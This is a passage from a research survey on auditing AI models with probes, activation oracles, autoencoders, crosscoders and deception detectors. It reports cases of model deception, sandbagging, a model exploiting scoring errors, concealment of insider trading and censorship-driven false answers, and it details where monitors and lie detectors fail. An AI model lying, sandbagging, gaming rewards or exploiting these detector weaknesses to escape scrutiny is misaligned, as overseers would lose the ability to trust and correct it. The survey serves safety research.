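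Simple probes can still work despite that loss. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the 70-million-parameter Pythia and applied it to translated activations from the 160-million-parameter version. It was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. The sparse autoencoders they translated worked poorly without further training, but starting from a translated one cut the computation needed to train a good autoencoder on the larger Pythia by 30% to 50%.

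Bonás and colleagues keep only the directions in which activations vary most, which can discard information a probe needs. In a synthetic experiment, Lee and Kondor added 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation to the activations. The accuracy of transfer through the directions of greatest variation fell from almost perfect to 57%, while the accuracy of their own method stayed at 99%.

Moving a probe between models also requires deciding which layers correspond. The usual choice is to match relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 goes with layer 14 of 28. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to rebuild each layer of the probe's model from a mixture of the other model's layers. The best mixtures drew on a band of neighbouring layers and varied with the input.

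The researchers tried this on 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Probes for wrong answers to trivia questions reached average AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69, depending on which model was larger, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when the layers were matched by relative depth. Better layer matching improved the probes, but they were still not strong detectors.

Results for small models from different families can be weaker still. When a linear map fitted on 10,000 general texts was used to move a probe for sports news between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe was only 71% accurate, compared with 97% between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2. Across families, a toxicity probe reached 64% and a sentiment probe was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

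These figures are hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.972 for sentiment between Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. Larger models may be more alike, and the choice of texts for fitting the map could also matter. Lee and Kondor found that more unlabelled text improved their results. Part of the gap may also come from the measure, since a general shift in scores can lower accuracy but not AUC.

### Using reference texts instead of a map

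Bakker and Louizos transfer probes without fitting a map between the models. They choose 300 to 600 reference texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. For each text, they join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector, so they don't have to match layers between models. They then compute the angle between a new text's vector and each anchor's vector in the same model. This gives a list of angles with the same length and order in every model, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's.

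The anchor method works perfectly if the target's activations are a rotated copy of the source's, because rotation leaves angles unchanged. Stretching some coordinates, as in the toy example, changes the angles. A ridge map could correct for that, but the anchor method relies on the distortion being small.

The table compares the transferred angle probes with own-model probes. The figures in the first three rows are averages over models from the group the researchers used to develop the method, with each model serving in turn as the target.

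| What the probe predicts | Own-model probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.836 |
| Correct maths solutions | 0.779 | 0.780 |
| Correct maths solutions, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.785 | 0.524 |

The maths probes use the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be right. On average, they worked as well on a new model as ordinary probes trained on that model. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they were barely better than guessing, although a probe trained on that model showed that it contained the information needed. This may be because GPT-OSS was the only model in the maths tests that sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, but it differs from the others in many other ways too. The trivia probes transferred well to GPT-OSS, so good transfer on one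 task is weak evidence of good transfer on another.

Probes also transferred poorly to weak target models. A probe for correct answers to exam questions had an AUC of 0.948 when transferred from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of the large model's own probe. Transfer from the large model to the small one was near chance. The small model's own probe reached only 0.682, so there was little in that model for a probe to detect.

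When Bakker and Louizos changed the prompts along with the model, the safety probes got worse. Probes trained on BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, had an AUC of 0.651 on Toxic-chat, which comes from real conversations. The real prompts were further from any of the anchors, which suggests that anchors should resemble the prompts the probe will be used on. The safety probes' detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate also fell more than their AUC.

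Probes can also avoid relying on a model's internal coordinates by reading its output probabilities. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trains probes on patterns in these probabilities to detect attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Without retraining, the probes transferred well between several models of the same family and gave useful results for many pairs from different families.

### Moving a steering vector

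A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Transferring a steering vector to another model is a harder test than transferring a probe, because the vector has to affect the second model's behaviour, not just correlate with it.

The same activation map can translate both probes and steering vectors, but the calculations differ. In the toy example, a steering vector (1, −1) in the source model raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1. The target stores (2x₂, x₁), so the equivalent steering vector there is (−2, 1), whereas the probe with weights (1, −1) became (−0.5, 1). A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so it changes as activations do, except that any constant offset in the map cancels. A probe's weights have to compensate for the change in activations to keep its output the same.

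Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language Gemma-2-2B replies in and transferred them to Gemma-2-9B. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages but hardly worked at all for others.

Bonás and colleagues transferred directions linked to harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to related models with up to 70 billion. They fitted the maps between models on harmless inputs only, and the transferred directions still changed how often the larger models proposed such calls. But they chose the layer and intervention strength separately for each larger model, which required a good deal of access to it.

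Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred safety directions from language models to image and video generators. They computed a direction in Llama, Mistral or Qwen by averaging the differences between 1,000 safe prompts and closely matched unsafe ones. They then used harmless prompts to map the direction into the generator, and rescaled it to suit the typical size of the generator's activations. The transferred direction reduced unsafe images about as much as one learned in the generator itself from unsafe data, with a similar effect on image quality.

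These models are more alike than they seem, because the intervention acts on the part of the image generator that processes the prompt, and in two of the generators that part is itself a Qwen model. Still, the result shows that a translated safety direction can control a model's behaviour without using unsafe examples from that model.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

If all capable models developed similar internal representations, translation would get easier as models improved. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data, and even on images instead of text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

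Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Some common measures give wider models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated, especially when there are few examples. The original test used 1,024 captioned images, and the models' vectors had up to eight times that many numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from, so their best match looks better by chance.

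To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data could produce. For one widely used measure of overall similarity, the correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on the Procrustes method, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But a measure of whether two models agree on each example's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which examples are close together, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

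Others dispute how to interpret the contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, not only in whether they use near or distant examples. It argues that the structure of relations converges more than the exact geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) puts the competing criteria in a single scheme and works out which differences between two representations affect each. On this view, the disagreement is partly about what "the same representation" means.

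None of these definitions quite captures what translating a probe requires. A linear map between two models may not exist even if they agree about neighbours, and models that differ in most respects can still match in the few directions a probe uses. The recalibrated evidence also compares language models with vision models, but most evaluators want to move probes between language models.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares language models more directly, measuring how well five of them agree on the distances between 160 texts. The average rank correlation was about 0.64 at the final layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the network. These correlations are well above chance, but they are lowest around the depth where Google's Gemini probes, for example, take their readings.

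How well a safety probe transfers depends partly on whether the two models represent its concept similarly. The usual explanation for similar representations is that all models learn from the same world. This gives reason to expect them for toxicity, violence and sentiment, which are properties of the text. Probes for toxicity and sentiment did transfer well from Qwen to Mistral.

Many safety tools try to detect properties of the model itself, such as whether it is about to refuse, believes what it is saying, knows that it is being tested or has a hidden goal. Developers shape many of these properties differently in post-training. Nguyen and colleagues found different refusal directions even in models built from the same base model. The closest evidence on whether probes for such properties transfer between model families comes from probes that predict a model's own mistakes. Their results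 range from matching a probe trained on the target model to near-chance performance on GPT-OSS.

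## Tools that describe a model's activations or compare two models

A probe detects only one property, which its developers have to choose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary words, about another model's activations, so an auditor can ask about a hidden goal or a secret without training a new detector.

### How an activation oracle works

In the 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog that introduced activation oracles, an oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers run the target on some text and save its activations. They give the copy a prompt containing a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word?" At an early layer of the copy, they add one saved activation to the vector at each placeholder. The copy then writes its answer in the usual way.

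The copy needs about a million training examples to learn to use these extra vectors. In roughly 600,000 of them, it has to identify the words just before or after the point where the researchers took the activation. In others, it has to say whether the text is positive in tone, or how the target was instructed to behave. The researchers have the original text, so they know the right answers.

The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets, including models fine-tuned to play Taboo, which give hints about a word but never say it. The oracles had been trained on activations only from the original model, before the fine-tuning that added the secret. They still matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks.

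An oracle starts as a copy of its target because the copy's layers already compute with vectors in the target's coordinates. A model from another family would have to learn those coordinates. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral's Ministral-8B to answer questions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. It got between 0% and 20% right on six kinds of factual question. A copy of Llama trained in the same way got between 41% and 84%.

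### One decoder for several model families

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gets much better results between model families by adding a small network called an adapter, which turns each activation from the target model into a series of vectors. A language model, Qwen3-4B, acts as the decoder, reading these vectors as if they were words and writing the answers.

The researchers first freeze the decoder and train the adapter until the decoder can reconstruct the target's input text from a single activation. They then train the adapter together with a small addition to the decoder's weights, using about 950,000 questions and answers about short texts. To reduce training, they can reuse the addition from an earlier target and train only a new adapter.

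The table shows how well different decoders answered questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The scores are BERTScores, which measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Decoder | Trained on | All questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B with adapter | Llama activations | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-4B with adapter | Llama activations | 0.369 | 0.402 |
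| Qwen3-4B with a new adapter only | Qwen activations, then Llama | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| Llama-8B as activation oracle | Llama activations | 0.362 | 0.397 |
| Llama-8B with LatentQA, an earlier method | Llama activations | 0.370 | 0.408 |

A Qwen decoder with half as many parameters as Llama decoded Llama's activations almost as well as Llama did. It scored 0.354 and 0.355 on two Gemma models and 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B. A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen decoder scored 0.388 on Llama, slightly above Llama's score on its own activations. All the scores are low and the differences between them are small by comparison, but the results suggest that using a decoder from another model family isn't a serious handicap for this task.

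However, the task tests whether the tool can recover text, not whether it can find unsafe behaviour. The questions cover facts, topics and summaries of passages of at most 64 tokens that the target has just read. A typical question is "What was this person's profession?" None is about whether the target is lying, pursuing a hidden goal or aware of being tested. An auditor already has the text, so recovering it from activations does not show that the tool can find anything new.

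"Universal" also refers only to the decoder. Each layer of each new target model needs its own adapter, and training one requires activations from that model. The adapter serves a similar purpose to the activation maps used to translate probes, but it is a larger, nonlinear network trained to produce readable answers.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

An oracle can answer correctly without detecting anything about the target's internal state. It may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. It may also answer from its own knowledge, since it is a capable language model.

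Li and colleagues tested the first possibility by giving ordinary models the original text and no activations. Llama answered 64% of the factual questions correctly, the same as the Llama reader trained with LatentQA. Ministral answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for its trained reader. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show whether a reader can find information that isn't in the text.

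To test the second possibility, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people. Readers that had not been trained on the biographies got none of the answers right. The researchers then trained the reader on the biographies, but not the target. The LatentQA reader gave answers that matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, even though the target's activations did not contain that information.

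The zero scores may exaggerate the problem. In a related experiment, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, a linear probe trained on the target's activations was only 18% to 38% accurate, so the activations may not have held much of this information in an easily readable form. The reversed experiment is harder to dismiss, and it matters for anyone who moves a reader from one developer's model to another's, because the two models contain different knowledge.

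*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 conference paper, tests released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks where recovering nearby text can't help. In one test, Qwen received either a complete maths problem or one with a necessary number missing. The researchers took activations from neutral phrases that appeared in Qwen's reasoning in both conditions, such as "That means we only need to". A longer account of the experiments, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that the oracle gave the same classification for both conditions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

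The researchers also tested the oracles on topics that the Chinese government censors. Qwen3-32B has learned facts about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, but it refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. When the researchers asked the oracle whether Qwen was hiding something, its answers always distinguished these topics from ordinary ones.

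Two simpler methods worked about as well or better. An ordinary copy of Qwen that saw only the conversation did about as well as the oracle, and gave more detail about what was being censored on the Uyghur and Falun Gong prompts. The oracle itself revealed censored facts more readily when the researchers gave it no activations. It had learned those facts in Qwen's original training, and its extra training as an oracle had apparently made it less likely to refuse. The test used only three sensitive prompts, but it shows that a correct statement from an oracle isn't enough to prove that the target's activations contained that information.

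The oracles sometimes picked up information that wasn't in the text. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a language model could detect any difference in Qwen's writing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles gave modestly fewer vague and false answers when they were trained on text the target model wrote and on questions that nearby text can't answer. An evaluator who borrows an oracle can check for both kinds of guessing by asking the same questions with the activations removed, and by giving the text alone to an ordinary model.

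### Flaws that the oracle's own model shares

An oracle can also miss something that is present in the activations. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues showed in August 2026 that this happens when the oracle is built from a model with the same flaw as the model under investigation.

The researchers used versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, trained to have one of two quirks, either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. Each quirk had seven versions, which were trained by different methods but showed the quirk equally often. The researchers built one oracle from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from an ordinary OLMo model.

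They ran all the quirky models on generic prompts, gave the activations to each oracle, and had a language model try to identify the quirk from the oracle's answers. The Italian-food oracle was consistently worse than the other two at finding the preference for Italian food, even in models that had acquired it through a different training method. The submarine oracle found that preference about as well as the ordinary oracle did. On the submarine models, the submarine oracle did worse and the Italian-food oracle did about as well as the ordinary one, so building an oracle from a quirky model had not made it worse in general.

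The same thing happened when the oracles received the difference between two models' activations, and in a separate test with Taboo models based on Gemma-2-9B. In that test, an oracle built from a Taboo model was much worse at recovering that model's secret word than an oracle built from the original Gemma. It was also somewhat worse at recovering other Taboo models' words, perhaps because all the Taboo models had learned to keep secrets.

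Fornasiere and colleagues think the oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present in its training activations. Roughly, an ordinary model's activation for a text x is m + d(x), where m is the model's average activation and d(x) depends on the text. Every training question is about the text, so the oracle learns to use d(x) and ignore m. For a model with an Italian-food quirk, the activation is m + q(x) + d(x), where q(x) is the part related to Italian food. This part may be stronger in texts about cooking, but it is present throughout training and no correct answer mentions it. So the oracle learns to ignore q(x) too, and still ignores it when it reads another model with the same quirk.

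An independent experiment on Qwen3-8B supports part of this explanation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) built oracles from Taboo models with five different secret words. For the models that gave the most helpful hints, an oracle built from the original Qwen recovered the exact word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles built from models with a different secret word and 35% for oracles built from models with the same word.

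A probe could still identify the secret word from activations inside their oracles, but the later layers failed to turn it into an answer. Removing the oracle's training from a group of middle layers made the right word more likely again. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the moon oracle did the opposite.

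An oracle built from one developer's model may therefore miss a flaw that the model shares with the target. Developers use similar training data and methods, so their models could easily share some flaws. If two companies' models both flatter users, for instance, an oracle built from one might not report flattery in the other. An outside evaluator would then see no sign of the problem and have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

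Nobody has yet tested this between model families. In both studies, the oracle and the target came from the same base model. If the proposed cause is right, an adapter could create a new blind spot, because researchers train it on activations from the model they want to investigate. It could learn to discard information about a flaw that is always present in that model, even if the decoder's own model doesn't have the flaw.

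The experiments also tested something close to the worst case. The models were small, and each oracle came from a model that fully expressed its quirk. A real flaw might develop gradually and be much weaker in the model used to build the oracle. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that oracles are most reliable for behaviour that a known fine-tuning step introduced, because the model then has an ancestor without the flaw. For flaws that arise in pretraining, there may be no such ancestor.

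### Natural language autoencoders

A different training method may reduce the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built natural language autoencoders, which describe activations instead of answering questions about them. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction of the activation, so it encourages the describing model to mention anything that varies between activations and helps to rebuild them, even if nobody thought to ask about it.

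In one test, the researchers built an autoencoder from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden tendency to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Building oracles this way had caused trouble, but the autoencoder's descriptions increasingly mentioned the hidden tendency as training went on, sometimes even for generic prompts. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring system's errors but did cover some of the resulting behaviours. This is a single case, and the researchers did not test an autoencoder built from a model without the tendency, which might have found more.

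These descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, an autoencoder might name a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking.

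Building an autoencoder for every new model also takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the released autoencoders could be reused on fine-tuned versions of the models they were built for. It measured how much of the variation in activations remained after the autoencoders turned the activations into words and back.

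For light fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, this share stayed about the same or rose. For Taboo versions of Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word, which an auditor would care about most. The autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training the same Qwen2.5 base model on a further 5.5 trillion tokens.

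Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the Taboo models, some descriptions named the secret word. On three Qwen models trained to give harmful advice, a language model graded the resulting audit reports from 1 to 5. The autoencoder averaged 2.67, an activation oracle 3.18 and an agent that could only question the models 1.80.

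### Comparing models without a written description

Researchers can look for unusual differences between two models without asking a language model to interpret the activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a base model to imitate the activations of its instruction-tuned version on harmless text, then measures how much their activations still differ on other topics. For Qwen2.5, the difference was largest on politically sensitive topics about China. For a Llama-2 pair, the difference on those topics was smaller than the average for harmless text.

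This measurement is better evidence of a real difference in Qwen than an oracle's answer, because no reader could have supplied the information from its own knowledge. But it only identifies a topic, not what the model does differently or whether anyone intended the difference.

The method needs two versions of the same model, but a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models, A and B, from their activations on the same texts. Each feature i has a single strength fᵢ for a given piece of text but two directions, aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B. The crosscoder approximates A's activation as the sum of fᵢaᵢ and B's as the sum of fᵢbᵢ, plus constant offsets.

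To find features that belong to only one model, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only A does. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so training favours shared features over the differences an auditor wants to find. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

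*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this by dividing the dictionary into three parts: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. Features in A's part have no direction in B, so they can't help reconstruct B's activations. In a simulation where the researchers knew which concepts were shared, this design found more of the concepts unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

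They then compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. The features unique to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The DeepSeek model had a Communist Party feature too, but this only weakly confirms the Qwen result because DeepSeek built the model on Qwen3-8B.

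The researchers checked these features by strengthening or weakening them while the models wrote. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Communist Party feature made it write propaganda, and weakening the feature made it give a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, the same intervention had almost no effect on Llama.

A test of whether each feature was unique to one model used a linear activation map to translate the feature into the other model, then compared its effects on the two models' writing. All the main features got the highest possible score for uniqueness. However, such maps lose information even between models in the same family, so the map itself could cause a translation to fail. A high score also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept, since Llama can discuss the Communist Party's positions without having a matching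 direction that controls its answers.

The results depended partly on chance. Across five training runs with different random starts or different amounts of space for unique features, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and the narrower Chinese political features only two or three times. Most of the features the crosscoder marked as unique did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the crosscoder to find candidates for further testing.

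A crosscoder can miss flaws that both models share. If both models flatter users in similar ways, the feature for flattery will probably be in the shared part of the dictionary, and a search for differences won't find it. Choosing a comparison model without the flaw would help, but an auditor looking for unknown flaws can't be sure which model that is.

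## Lie detectors trained on one kind of deception

A false sentence is only a lie if the model that writes it believes something else. This makes lies harder to detect than toxic language, which is visible in the text. Lie detectors often fail on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, even on the same model, and their training examples seem to be a large part of the problem.

### Why most training lies are staged

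Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that developers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as lies or as honest statements. Models lie most readily when a prompt casts them as a character with something to hide, and then it is unclear whether they are deceiving anyone. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent covering up an incident at the facility it was guarding, it assured the president that everything was secure. It also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story.

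A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and they think it probably believed this. Other false statements may be reflexes. For example, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to mislead her.

Clear, spontaneous lies are rare, so researchers stage them. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues distinguish four ways of producing examples of a behaviour:

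- **Natural:** the model does it in response to an ordinary request.
- **Incentivised:** the prompt gives the model a reason to do it, such as a threat of shutdown, but doesn't ask for it.
- **Prompted:** the prompt tells the model to do it.
- **Off-policy:** another model or a person writes the text, and researchers record the studied model's activations as it processes that text.

The first three are on-policy, meaning the studied model wrote the text itself. Kirch and colleagues trained probes for eight behaviours and found that off-policy training hurt some probes more than others. Training on a different subject domain hurt performance more, and deception probes lost the most AUC when the domain changed.

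Behaviours visible in the text should survive such changes better. A probe can learn to recognise bulleted lists from text the model didn't write, because a list looks the same whoever wrote it. But when a researcher puts someone else's false sentence into a model's reply, the model may represent the sentence as false, but it did not produce it to deceive anyone. The probe can then learn only what accompanied the lie, such as an instruction or a tone.

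Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a widely copied method for training deception probes, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases they insert the same unfinished fact, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's reply, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Because the researchers supply the replies, the training data contains no lies that the model chose to tell.

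The Apollo probe still had AUCs of at least 0.96 on tests such as one in which a trading bot hides insider trading from its manager. It also appeared to catch at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73%.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often a label for whether a model was told to lie matches a label for whether it actually lied. Suppose half the examples tell the model to be honest and half tell it to lie, and it lies at rate h under the honest instruction and rate d under the deceptive one. The labels then agree in ½[(1 − h) + d] of cases. If h is 5% and d is 60%, they agree 77.5% of the time, so a lie detector trained on the instruction labels would have the wrong label for 22.5% of its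 examples.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training detectors on a model's own lies solves the problem. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings. In many settings, they asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked again under pressure, for instance with the model acting as a company's spokesperson. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged whether the second was really a lie. This review changed about a quarter of the labels.

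The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied, using half the lie types for training and the rest for testing. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help. A detector trained on one kind of false denial of ability also worked on models that deliberately chose bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

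Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that open-weight models wrote. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained separate probes for four of the benchmark's models, using lies the models were instructed to tell. With the most data and access to the models' layers, the probes had an average AUC of 0.99 on this kind of lie and 0.67 on others. They were no better than guessing when Llama or Mistral gave a wrong answer to avoid helping a user with harmful plans. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data improved detection of instructed lies but usually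 worsened detection of other kinds.

| Detector | AUC on familiar lies | AUC on unfamiliar lies |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues: fine-tuned Gemma-3 models | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Goyal and colleagues: probes on four large models | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Probes on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters | 0.88–0.91 | 0.47 |

The last row comes from a small test with three of Apollo's datasets, in which each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. Probes trained on role-play ranked examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) backwards on all five models, with AUCs of 0.16 to 0.27. Reversing the scores would give a fairly good detector, but nobody can know they need reversing without labelled examples.

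This test changed the format of the replies as well as the kind of lie. The role-play replies were free text, while the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers. All the replies were also off-policy, meaning that a larger Llama model wrote them rather than the five models themselves.

### What the detectors learn instead

A detector can do well on familiar lies by learning something that usually accompanies them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. On Llama-3.3-70B, most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94.

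However, the persona's instructions revealed which answers were false. When the researchers put both answers after the same persona instructions, the AUC of Apollo's probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Cooney and colleagues had designed a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", and its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

Many of the probes seem to have learned to detect disobedience. In one test, the researchers asked for an answer in square brackets, then gave the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, because they treated the answer that broke the formatting rule as the lie.

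Better training data helped a great deal. The researchers added examples in which the instructions demand a false answer, so telling the truth means disobeying. A probe trained on this data had an AUC of 0.98 when both answers followed the same persona instructions, and its AUC was at least 0.90 in every persona test on three models. The researchers designed the data to remove the confusions they tested for, so others may remain.

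*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes do catch sabotage and deception that models don't put into words. For some of the data, the researchers have a model play a deceptive or an honest persona for several exchanges, then delete the persona's instructions but keep the conversation, so a probe can't detect deception from the instructions.

Wording can also mislead detectors. In one Liars' Bench dataset, models claim not to know the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. In 125 of Llama's 139 lies, the model denies knowing the answer, so a rule that only checks for such a denial reaches an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations.

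Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest replies that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On Llama, directions derived from deceptive and honest role-play separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did. They also built a direction from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer. This direction separated the lies from the honest replies on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

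Some supposed lies may contain no deception for a detector to find. Hopkins and colleagues used examples to teach models that the starred option was always correct, then asked them to explain their choices. The models gave reasons based on the question and never mentioned the star. But a model may have no internal record of the star's influence, in which case it is inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one.

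### One direction or several?

A single probe could catch every kind of deception only if all kinds shared something in the model's activations. Natarajan and colleagues looked for such a probe by training 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts explained less than 3%.

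They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Apollo's original instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That figure is too optimistic, because the researchers used each dataset's own labels to pick the probe, and the best of 16 scores will partly reflect luck.

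Luck doesn't explain all of it, because when the researchers picked a probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also created scenarios where they knew the kind of deception in advance. The matching probe beat Apollo's in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only eight. The kinds of deception overlap, since the probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies gave very similar scores. Matching a probe to the deception seems to help, but an auditor has to know what kind to expect.

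Yoo and Skapars (2026) argue in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that a more general signal exists and that ordinary probes miss it. They trained probes on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and found the 100 directions along which the model's activations varied most, called principal components. They then limited the probes to a few of these components, chosen in two ways.

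| Lies in the test | Ordinary role-play probe | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen using labelled test lies | Probe trained on the test lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

With the right 13 or 14 components, a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the test lies. But finding those components required labelled test lies, and an evaluator who has those can train a new probe instead. The language model was given only examples from the role-play data and used to select components that expressed a general contrast. Its choices closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars used only one model and one training dataset, so the method may work differently with others.

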